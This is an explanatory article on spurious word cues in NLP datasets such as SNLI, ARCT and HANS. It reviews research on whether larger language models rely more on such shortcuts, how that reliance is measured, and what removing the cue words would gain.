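# Do larger language models lean more on spurious word cues, and do they gain more when distracting words are removed?

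## What a spurious word cue is and how reliance on it is measured

A spurious word cue is a word or phrase that correlates with a particular label in a dataset but does not determine it. For example, a popular director's name may appear mostly in favourable film reviews. A language model that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable can then score well by relying on the name, but its score falls on reviews where the name does not predict the verdict.

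Language models have grown from around a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to hundreds of billions, and it isn't obvious how this growth should affect their reliance on spurious word cues. A larger model may need the cue less because it gets more out of the rest of the text. But it may also be better at picking up any regularity in a dataset, including spurious ones. The answer matters for input editing, a simple remedy that deletes or rewrites the suspect words before the model receives the text. If larger models rely more on these words, they should gain more when the words are removed.

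### Where the cues come from

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints a typical result for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" for entailment, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" for neutral, and "A woman is not taking money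 for any of her sticks" for contradiction.

All three sentences correctly complete the worker's assignment, but each also shows a habit. To write an entailed sentence, workers dropped detail, writing "animal" for "dog" or "at least" for an exact number. To write a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation, about the quickest way to produce one, or described the people in the picture as asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged these habits, because the worked example in the SNLI guidelines contained "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

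Thousands of such choices make some words much more common under one label than under the others. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that in SNLI, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 84% of the 31 occurrences of "no" and 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". In MultiNLI, a later dataset that adds fiction, letters and telephone speech, "never", "no" and "nothing" top the list of cues compiled by computer in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021). The pattern comes from how people made the data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced training sets but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

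A dataset artefact is a regularity, left by the way a dataset was made, that lets a model predict labels without doing the task. Word cues are one kind, and sentence length is another. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. A shortcut is a decision rule built on a spurious cue, such as "answer contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains *never*". It fails wherever the cue no longer predicts the label.

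A model can pick up shortcuts in more than one way. In fine-tuning, developers take a model trained on a large body of general text and train it further on labelled examples of one task, so the artefacts of those examples become encoded in the model's weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model a handful of examples in the prompt, so any cue it follows must come from those examples or from its earlier training.

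### Baselines that get only part of the input

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much the artefacts reveal by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier couldn't do NLI as intended, so any accuracy above chance must come from something in the hypotheses themselves. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

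This is the best-known partial-input baseline. Such a baseline is a model given too little of the input to do the task, so its accuracy shows how well artefacts alone predict the answer. Poliak and colleagues tested a neural version on ten NLI datasets. It clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six, with the largest relative gains where workers had written the hypotheses from scratch. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On SICK, whose sentence pairs came from rules that rewrote existing sentences, it did no better than guessing the most common label. Later researchers extended the idea by deleting words from the benchmark items themselves.

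A high score on part of the input isn't always a sign of a bad dataset. One of the ten datasets has hypotheses of the form "X was sentient", and the baseline correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. This is knowledge about the world, as Poliak and colleagues acknowledge, even though the baseline didn't use the premise. A low score also doesn't guarantee that a full model is doing well. On *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a benchmark built to be hard for models, hypothesis-only versions of RoBERTa (a widely used model from 2019) performed poorly, but the full RoBERTa was not much better in the two later rounds of the benchmark. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the test items.

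More important for the question of size, a partial-input baseline measures the dataset, not whether another model trained on both sentences uses the giveaway words. Huang and Zhu make this point and propose a separate test that compares a model's accuracy on items with and without the cue. They also took models trained on full SNLI pairs and withheld the premise only at test time. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 45.3%, and that of ESIM, an older network without large-scale pre-training, fell from 87.4% to 59.6%. Huang and Zhu conclude that RoBERTa is the more robust of the two. This conclusion is somewhat hasty, because some of each drop may come from the empty premise being unlike anything in the training data.

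### Should any single word predict the label?

So far we have relied on intuition to call a cue spurious, such as the intuition that "cat" should have no bearing on entailment. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) replaced that intuition with a rule. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label on its own. Given the presence of any word, the probability of each label should be 1/2 in a task with two labels, and 1/3 in SNLI, which has three. They argue that meaning comes from the way words combine. "Amazing" is common in favourable reviews, but it also occurs under negation and in sarcasm, so a competent reader would never judge a review by that word alone. On this view, *every* correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, and a model that picks one up has learned something about the people who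 wrote the data.

Gardner and colleagues also model how the correlations arise. In their model, an annotator draws examples from an unbiased source, but when a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the annotator discards the example with probability *r* and draws again. Both labels are equally common among the candidates containing the word, but those with the favoured label always survive, while the others survive with probability 1 − *r*. The favoured label's share among the surviving examples is therefore 1/(2 − *r*). This is one half with no bias and two thirds at *r* = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as *r* does. Gathering more data from the same annotators doesn't help, because the observed share converges to the biased value. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of the outcome and don't claim that annotators really work this way.

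The argument yields a test. For a word that occurs *n* times, let *p̂* be the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and let *p*₀ be the share expected without bias. Then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

counts how many standard errors the observed share lies above the expected one. Take an invented case: "seldom" occurs 900 times in a dataset with three labels, 400 of them in contradictions. The observed share is 0.444, the expected share 0.333 and the standard error 0.0157, which gives *z* ≈ 7.1. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once and tightened the threshold accordingly, to a *z* of about 5, so "seldom" would count as an artefact. Had it occurred 90 times with 40 contradictions, the share would be the same but *z* only about 2.2, and it would pass as noise.

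The test accounts for word frequency, so it flags many words that a ranking by share alone would miss. In SNLI, the highest-scoring words for "neutral" are "for" and "to". These mild associations seem to affect models' predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a small fine-tuned model (ALBERT-base). Its average probability for "contradiction" was 12.5 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may misrepresent what the model does with the same words in context.

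The claim that all such correlations are spurious drew objections. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) built a toy grammar for short reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". In this grammar, neither the verb phrase nor the adjective predicts the sentiment only if exactly half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones use a negated verb phrase ("wasn't disappointing"). No real body of text is so balanced, and larger grammars require more such conditions, so almost every word will correlate with some label. In his view, telling which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task. For example, "pizza" and "delicious" may both correlate with praise, but replacing the pizza with a film doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing the adjective can reverse it. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves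 spurious cues in a dataset, while too much also removes meaningful signal.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, expressed this difference as two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that an example would lose its label if another word that fits the context replaced the original. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores low on sufficiency, since many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. It scores high on necessity because, without it, a reader of "The differential will not grow" can no longer tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise.

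Both kinds of word can serve as a shortcut, and both are spurious cues in the sense that they go with a label without determining it. An editor can delete a director's name without harm, but deleting "not" may remove the information needed for the right answer along with the shortcut. If a model did worse after that deletion, the result would show only that it needed the word.

### Three measures of exposure

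Exposure is the extent to which a model's predictions depend on spurious cues. Researchers usually estimate it with an anti-shortcut test set, made up of items on which following the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues built one by keeping only the test items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Researchers can then report at least three measures: the drop, which is accuracy on ordinary items minus accuracy on anti-shortcut items, in percentage points; accuracy on the anti-shortcut items alone; and the retained share, which is the fraction of a model's above-chance accuracy on ordinary items that remains on anti-shortcut items.

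Suppose a task has two equally common labels, so that guessing earns 50%. A small model scores 80% on ordinary items and 70% on anti-shortcut items. A large model scores 92% and 80%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 80 − 70 = 10 points | 92 − 80 = 12 points | Small |
| Accuracy on anti-shortcut items | 70% | 80% | Large |
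| Retained share | 20/30 = 67% | 30/42 = 71% | Large |

The drop suggests that the larger model leans more on the cue, but either of the other figures, calculated from the same four numbers, suggests the opposite. Settling this by majority vote among measures would be a mistake, since it's easy to invent others. For instance, one could compare how much the error rate grows. The small model's rises from 20% to 30%, or 1.5 times, while the large model's rises from 8% to 20%, or 2.5 times.

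Accuracy on texts where the cue misleads is the relevant measure for choosing a model for such texts, and it favors the large model. The drop in accuracy shows how far a benchmark score overstates a model's ability. The retained share adjusts for higher-scoring models having more accuracy to lose, but when accuracy on the anti-shortcut items falls below chance, it turns negative and can't be read as a share.

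For input editing, the drop in accuracy matters most. If the anti-shortcut items are otherwise no harder than the ordinary ones, a perfect edit could recover 12 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. So the large model could gain more from editing even though it is more accurate on every kind of item.

The measures sometimes agree in real results. Gururangan and colleagues tested three NLI systems on the items their classifier had missed. The weakest system's accuracy fell from 84.7% on the full SNLI test set to 69.4% on those items, and the strongest system's fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. The strongest system had the smaller drop (13.8 points against 15.3) and the higher remaining accuracy. It also kept a larger share of its above-chance accuracy (74% against 70%, with chance at one third).

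All three figures depend on which anti-shortcut items the experimenter picks. Joshi and colleagues showed how much this choice matters for word overlap, which is a cue because hypotheses that repeat the premise's words tend to be entailed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested it on two sets of high-overlap items. On the items from MultiNLI, accuracy was 97.1% on entailed items and 93.6% on the rest, a gap of 3.5 points. On HANS, a test set written to expose the overlap shortcut, the gap was 43.7 points. The non-entailed HANS items also require handling language that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably", so an unknown part of the larger gap reflects unfamiliar grammar. Filtering an existing test set can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a cue for the other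 two labels.

### What else changes with size

Joshi and colleagues ran the same comparison on BERT-base, which has roughly a third as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, and found far wider gaps of 13.9 points on the MultiNLI items and 86.3 on HANS. Besides size, the two models differ in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. RoBERTa's developers used much more text than BERT's, dropped one of BERT's two training exercises (judging whether one sentence follows another) and changed how they masked the words that the model had to fill in. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison between models of nearly the same size, in which RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base on HANS by around 20% in accuracy. Some of the difference between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large is therefore due to pre-training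 rather than size.

Larger models also tend to differ in architecture and in how they are used. BERT and RoBERTa process a whole input at once, and researchers usually fine-tune them. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, predicts text from left to right, and researchers usually prompt it. In one comparison that Du and colleagues review, prompted GPT-3 scored slightly below fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary items and above them on most of the harder test sets. GPT-3 was hundreds of times larger, but it also had not been trained on the skewed dataset, and that alone could account for the result. Another study in the same review held size constant by using only RoBERTa-large and varied the training. Without any labelled examples, the model did well on tests of the overlap shortcut, but it began to rely on the shortcut as the number of labelled examples grew.

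Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on written instructions paired with good answers, also complicates comparisons of model size. A study may compare a small model without this tuning to a large model with it, and the instruction data may include the benchmarks that supply the test items. Developers also make some small models by compressing larger ones, and Du and colleagues report that compressed models are markedly less robust than the originals. A fair test of size needs models from one family, with the same pre-training text and objective and the same training on the task. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike comparing BERT-base with GPT-3.

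## BERT on the argument reasoning test: a near-human score built on the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), which tests whether a system can pick out the assumption that makes an argument work. BERT-large's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. In what is now one of the best-known cases of a benchmark score failing to hold up under scrutiny, they concluded that the model understood nothing about the arguments.

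### The task and the scores

Every ARCT item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that leads from the reason to the claim. One item from the test set, slightly reworded, runs as follows:

- **Claim:** Google isn't a harmful monopoly
- **Reason:** People are free to avoid Google
- **Correct warrant:** Other search engines do not redirect to Google
- **Alternative warrant:** Every other search engine redirects to Google

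The claim follows if the other search engines are independent, because people who avoid Google can use one of them instead. But if they all lead back to Google, people have no real choice, and the opposite claim follows. In every item, the reason combined with the alternative warrant supports the negation of the claim.

The task looked hard at first. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, tried a program that compared the two warrants by the likelihood of their word sequences. The program did no better than chance on the test set, and the paper took its results as a sign that looking at words and phrases could not solve the task. *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, the report on a competition that used the 1,970 items, describes 21 systems, many of which hardly beat guessing.

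Niven and Kao trained each of their models 20 times from different random starting points. Their simplest model, a bag of vectors, ignores word order. Another, the BiLSTM, is an older kind of network that processes words in sequence in both directions.

| Test accuracy (%) | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained humans | 90.9 | | |
| Untrained humans | 79.8 | | |
| BERT-large | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
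| BERT-base | 62.3 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Bag of vectors | 56.4 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| BiLSTM | 55.2 | 55.2 | 59.2 |

BERT-large failed to train in five of its 20 runs and scored near chance in those. The other 15 runs averaged 71.6%, about level with the competition winner's 71.1%. The "near-human" score is from the best run, but it was compared with the average person. The median run was almost nine points below untrained humans. That is still surprisingly good for a model that had only 1,210 training items and no obvious source for the world knowledge they require.

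### How much "not" gives away

Niven and Kao examined the items that BERT consistently got right across runs and found that it was exploiting cue words in the warrants, especially "not". They describe a cue *k* with three numbers. Its applicability, α, is the number of items in which *k* occurs in one warrant but not the other. A cue that occurs in both or neither can't help in choosing between them. Its productivity, π, is the share of applicable items in which the warrant containing *k* is correct. Its coverage, ξ, is α/*n*, where *n* is the number of items in the dataset. Since each item has two candidate warrants, following a cue beats guessing if π is above 1/2.

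Here is an invented set of five items, with the claims and reasons left out:

| Item | Correct warrant | Wrong warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buses do not run at night | Buses run at night |
| 2 | Parents do not read the forms | Parents read the forms |
| 3 | The tax does not hurt the poor | The tax hurts the poor |
| 4 | Tourists like the old bridge | Tourists do not like the old bridge |
| 5 | Shops do not close early | Shops do not open late |

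"Not" is applicable in items 1 to 4, so α = 4 and the coverage is 4/5. It appears in the correct warrant in three of those four, so the productivity is 3/4. Picking the warrant with "not" in those four items and guessing on the fifth gives an expected accuracy of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70%, without any understanding of the arguments.

In ARCT as a whole, "not" has a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. The signal is stronger in the training items, where productivity is 65% and coverage 66%. In the test items, coverage rises to 77% but productivity is only 52%. The same arithmetic gives the rule a score of about 51.5% on the test set, so "not" alone explains almost none of BERT's 77% score. Niven and Kao present "not" as the strongest of many cues. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", also carried some signal, as did pairs such as "will not". They also found that the items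 that were reliably easy for BERT depended less on "not" than those that were reliably easy for the two simpler models. They infer that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler combinations.

To measure the combined effect of these cues, Niven and Kao trained models on the warrants alone, a partial-input baseline. BERT-large reached 71.2% in its best run, with a median of 67.5%. The bag of vectors did slightly better on warrants alone than on whole arguments. BERT-large's best run rose to 75.0% when the reason was added to the warrants, and to 73.2% when the claim was added instead. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that the total, 77%, accounts for all of BERT's performance.

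That sum makes the evidence look tidier than it is, because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. The medians don't follow the same pattern. Adding the reason to the warrants gave a median of 57.4%, and adding the claim gave 50.3%, both lower than with warrants alone. A warrants-only model could also benefit from knowledge of the world. For example, other search engines don't redirect to Google, so a well-informed reader might prefer that warrant without seeing the claim. The comparison of medians is more reliable, and it shows that adding the claim and the reason together to the warrants improved BERT-large's score by less than four points.

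### Balancing the test with mirrored items

Deleting "not" wouldn't have helped here, because the Google warrant would become "Other search engines do redirect to Google", which means nearly the same thing as the other candidate. Niven and Kao instead left the warrants unchanged and made the cue uninformative.

1. Take an original item, in which the correct warrant is the one with "not".
2. Negate the claim, so that it becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly". Leave the reason and the wording of both warrants alone.
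3. Swap the labels. The reason plus the alternative warrant always supported the negated claim, so the alternative is now correct.
4. Put the new item into the test set next to the original.

Every warrant is now correct once and wrong once. In the toy set, this raises the applicability of "not" from 4 to 8, lowers its productivity from 3/4 to 1/2, and leaves its coverage at 80%. Any rule that uses only the warrants must score 50%, even if it relies on cues that nobody has noticed. Most of the negated claims in the validation and test sets already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest.

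On the balanced set, BERT-large's median accuracy was 50.5% and its best run reached 53.3%. Its median margin above chance was about 2% of its margin on the original set.

Niven and Kao write that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which goes a little further than their result. A model scores 50% on the combined set of original and mirrored items if it chooses the same warrant whether or not the claim is negated. A model with some real grasp of how reasons and warrants fit together would do this if it overlooked negation in the claim. It would score 77% on the originals, 23% on their mirror images and 50% overall. Niven and Kao report one figure for the combined set, so we can't tell this model from one that only follows word cues. The warrants-only scores make cue-following much the likelier explanation, though, and a model that overlooks what an argument is arguing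 for hasn't understood the argument anyway.

What the collapse shows also depends on the training data. According to the paper's text, BERT was trained on the original data, but the caption to the balanced results mentions "adversarial training and validation sets", meaning mirrored ones. If the text is right, the collapse shows what BERT picked up from skewed data, but not what it could have learned from balanced data. Niven and Kao mention that training on the negated items raises accuracy above chance, but they attribute this to new cues that span the claim and the warrant.

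Results on a second dataset, COPA, are more hopeful. COPA asks for the likelier cause or effect of a given event. For "The woman hummed to herself", the right cause is "She was in a good mood" and the wrong one is "She was nervous". *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) applied the mirroring idea to this dataset. COPA items can't be mirrored by negating a claim, so five fluent English speakers wrote a new premise for each of the 500 training items, such as "The woman trembled", that made the wrong answer right. The cues in COPA were weaker than in ARCT. The word "a" had the highest coverage, at 21.2%, and a productivity of 57.5%.

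The researchers then split COPA's ordinary test items into easy ones, which a model could solve from the two answers alone, and hard ones, which it could not.

| Accuracy (%) | Original training: easy | Original training: hard | Balanced training: easy | Balanced training: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 83.9 | 71.9 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.6 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Balanced training closed the gap between easy and hard items for both models and raised accuracy on the hard items. Part of that rise came from doubling the number of training items. When trained on half of the balanced set, BERT-large scored 72.8% on hard items and RoBERTa-large 85.4%, hardly more than after the original training, but the gaps were still much smaller than before, at 4.0 and 2.0 points. So BERT relied on the cues when they were available but could manage without them. The two models are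 almost the same size, at 340 and 355 million parameters, so size can't explain why RoBERTa's gap was only half of BERT's after the original training.

### Base against Large

On the original ARCT items, BERT-large beat BERT-base by 6.1 points at the median and 8.5 points in the best run. The larger model may have been better at exploiting cues, since there was apparently nothing else to exploit. Niven and Kao report scores on the balanced items only for BERT-large, but they state that all their models fell to chance. If BERT-base also ended at about 50%, its median score fell by about 15 points and BERT-large's by about 21.

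By that measure the larger model is more exposed. But when all models fall to 50, each model's drop is its original score minus 50, so the highest scorer always looks the most exposed. The other two measures show no difference, because both models end up at chance and retain almost nothing. At most, this suggests that extra capacity helped BERT exploit weak cues more fully when it had no better method. It doesn't show which model would rely more on cues in a task that both could do.

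Even the original gap between BERT-base and BERT-large is uncertain, because the standard deviations between runs, 7 points for BERT-base and 9 for BERT-large, were both larger than the difference in their medians. Excluding BERT-large's five failed runs while keeping all 20 of BERT-base's would bias the comparison in favor of the larger model. The most useful comparison would be between the two models on warrants alone, but Niven and Kao report that experiment only for BERT-large.

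Testing models without fine-tuning them on ARCT's labels avoids the unstable training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*. For each warrant, they joined the reason, the warrant and the claim into one text. They then took the model's choice to be the text whose words it assigned a higher average probability.

| Accuracy without fine-tuning (%) | Original items | Balanced items |
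|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| BERT-large | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| XLNet-base | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| XLNet-large | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.3 | 59.9 |

None of the six models did better on the original items than on the balanced ones, so the skew in the original set did not visibly help them. That fits the view that fine-tuning taught BERT the cues. In every pair, the larger model also scored higher on the balanced set, where warrant cues are useless. Although these leads are small and XLNet-large was trained on much more text than XLNet-base, the leads point in the opposite direction from the drops.

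The same researchers also altered test items so that the right answer flipped. "People usually like wealth" is more sensible than "People hardly like wealth", but replacing "like" with "hate" reverses the preference. They counted a model as consistent if it got both versions right or both wrong, which random guessing would achieve half the time. RoBERTa-large was consistent 44% of the time when the change replaced words, 33% when it deleted them and 29% when it added them. A score below 50% means the model mostly kept its first choice after the right answer had changed, as BERT seems to have done with the mirrored claims. The larger model was more consistent in 12 of 16 comparisons within a model family.

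### Single words and classes of words

Huang and Zhu ask whether a model reacts to one particular word or to a whole class, such as all negations. Their program searches a dataset for features that correlate with a label about as strongly in the training items as in the test items. These features include single words, negation, sentiment, tense, spelling errors and word overlap. The program then compares a model's accuracy on test items with and without each cue. Much higher accuracy with the cue suggests that the model exploits it.

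Huang and Zhu applied this to ten datasets. Over the 46 cues they list, the absolute difference averaged about 10 points for fastText, the simple word-counting classifier, and about 5 for BERT and RoBERTa. In MultiNLI, the presence of "no" raised fastText's accuracy by 19.5 points, BERT's by 1.2 and RoBERTa's by 3.3. When they balanced the labels of test items containing "no", fastText predicted "contradiction" even more often than the skewed training data warranted. BERT and RoBERTa followed the skew only moderately.

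They also cautiously suggest that fastText tends to pick up single words, while BERT and RoBERTa appear more sensitive to classes such as negation and sentiment. This would make sense because a model that has learned that "not", "never" and "n't" have similar meanings could treat them as one cue, and deleting a single word from the list would then achieve little. ARCT offers little support for this. BERT's difference was −1.0 for the word "not" and +6.3 for negation in general, which fits this explanation, but RoBERTa's was negative for both (−12.0 and −8.2). FastText scored 50.2% on ARCT, so it hadn't learned anything there that could count as a preference for single words. The measure also suits this dataset poorly. "Not" is right in only 52% of the applicable test items, so a model that always follows it gains almost nothing, and its small difference makes it look as if it ignored the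 word.

Huang and Zhu don't give the sizes of their BERT and RoBERTa models, and fastText differs from both in nearly every way, not only size. Their study is therefore better evidence of how pre-trained models compare with simple ones than of how large models compare with small ones.

### Later models

RoBERTa improved on the original ARCT items but not on the balanced ones. In Huang and Zhu's tests, its score dropped from 77.3% on the original items to exactly 50% on the balanced ones. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several of the 2018 competition systems in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*. They largely confirmed the published scores, but the systems fell below chance on the revised data.

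More recent language models do far better on the original items. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) gave models four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on the task. Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 0.908, Qwen3 (32 billion) 0.876 and Mistral (22 billion) 0.779. These scores are macro-F1, which is close to accuracy when both answers are about equally common. Scores rose with model size, but the three models come from different developers and also differ in training.

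Those scores probably depend less on "not" than BERT's did. Four examples are hardly enough for a model to learn a regularity that holds 65% of the time, and the untuned models of 2019 did not benefit from it. But ARCT has been public since 2017, so these models may have trained on its items. Ajjour and colleagues also used the original items, so a model could have scored 0.908 without using the claim. Running the same prompts on the mirrored items would show whether the model uses the claim.

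## Word overlap in fine-tuned models: larger models rely on it less

On ARCT, every BERT model fell to chance once the word cues stopped working, so the test couldn't show whether size helps a model perform without them. Word overlap allows a clearer comparison because only some fine-tuned models overcome it.

"The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. A model that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise gets this pair wrong, but the rule works well on MultiNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs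 with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

### HANS

To test whether models use the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 short sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. It targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The shortcut gives the right answer only for the half of the pairs in which the first sentence entails the second. The last two columns give BERT-base's accuracy after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

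| Shortcut: the premise entails... | Pair on which it fails | Shortcut right (%) | Shortcut wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99 | 4 |
| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98 | 16 |

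BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, but on HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), so word overlap probably didn't mislead them. Linguists averaged 97%.

BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object trade places, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yet earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore mostly blamed MultiNLI, because training on it did little to make BERT use this ability when judging entailment. When they added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS. BERT could still learn new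 shortcuts. When the only passives in the added pairs were non-entailed examples, it labeled every entailed passive as non-entailed too.

### Comparing sizes within a family

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared small and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pre-trained model of the same period. They used three tasks, each with a test set in which the two texts share most of their words:

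- **NLI:** models trained on MultiNLI took the lexical-overlap part of HANS.
- **Paraphrase detection:** models trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora took PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"
- **Reading comprehension:** models trained on SQuAD 2.0 had to decide whether a passage answers a question. For the test, crowd workers reworded 365 questions to reuse the passage's words. One passage puts Arizona to the east and Mexico to the south, and the question "What is at the south border with Arizona?" has no answer.

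Their measure, HEUR, is the accuracy on items where overlap points to the right answer minus the accuracy on items where it misleads. It works like the drop, except that both groups of items have high overlap. They fine-tuned each model six times and took the median. These are the results after six epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary items | Overlap helps | Overlap misleads | HEUR |
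|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NLI** | | | | |
| BERT-tiny (4 million parameters) | 68.6 | 97.6 | 2.7 | 94.9 |
| BERT-mini (11 million) | 76.0 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 28.4 |
| BERT-medium (41 million) | 81.0 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 37.1 |
| BERT-base (110 million) | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large (340 million) | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |
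| **Paraphrase detection** | | | | |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.6 | 90.1 | 21.9 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.9 | 94.8 | 23.9 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | 90.1 | 91.6 | 10.6 | 81.0 |
| ELECTRA-base | 91.8 | 89.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 92.5 | 93.7 | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| **Reading comprehension** | | | | |
| ELECTRA-small | 72.9 | 89.7 | 32.6 | 57.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 83.5 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 18.8 |

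Bandel and colleagues also report results after one epoch, and for a version of the reading task in which models had to mark the answer in the passage. That makes 14 comparisons between a base model and its large counterpart. The large model was more accurate on the misleading items in all 14, and its HEUR was lower in 12. In the other two, both on paraphrase detection, the large model's accuracy gain over the base model was smaller on the misleading items than on the others.

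A model can have a low HEUR and still perform poorly. BERT-mini has a lower HEUR than BERT-medium, but its two accuracies average 49.5%, no better than guessing. BERT-base isn't much better at 53%. BERT-large averages 75% and RoBERTa-large 96%, so only these larger models combine a small gap with accuracy well above chance.

Neutralising overlap can at most correct the errors a model makes on the misleading items. On HANS, that could gain RoBERTa-base up to 23 points and RoBERTa-large up to 8, so the larger model has less to gain. On PAWS, both models get more than three quarters of the misleading items wrong, and the possible gain is almost the same for both.

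### Longer training and rare counterexamples

Between the first and sixth epochs, BERT-large's accuracy on ordinary items rose by less than a point, while its accuracy on misleading HANS items rose from 27.6% to 68.0%. RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the misleading items rose from 9.7% to 76.8%. BERT-base improved less than its HEUR suggests. The gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5, but in large part because accuracy on the helpful items fell from 97.3% to 62.0%. BERT-base had stopped answering "entailment" by default, but it had not learned to distinguish helpful pairs from misleading ones.

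In a few cases, such as ELECTRA-large on the reading task, HEUR didn't fall after the first epoch. Bandel and colleagues found that HEUR had been higher halfway through that epoch, so these models may have learned to rely on the shortcut and then largely stopped before the epoch ended.

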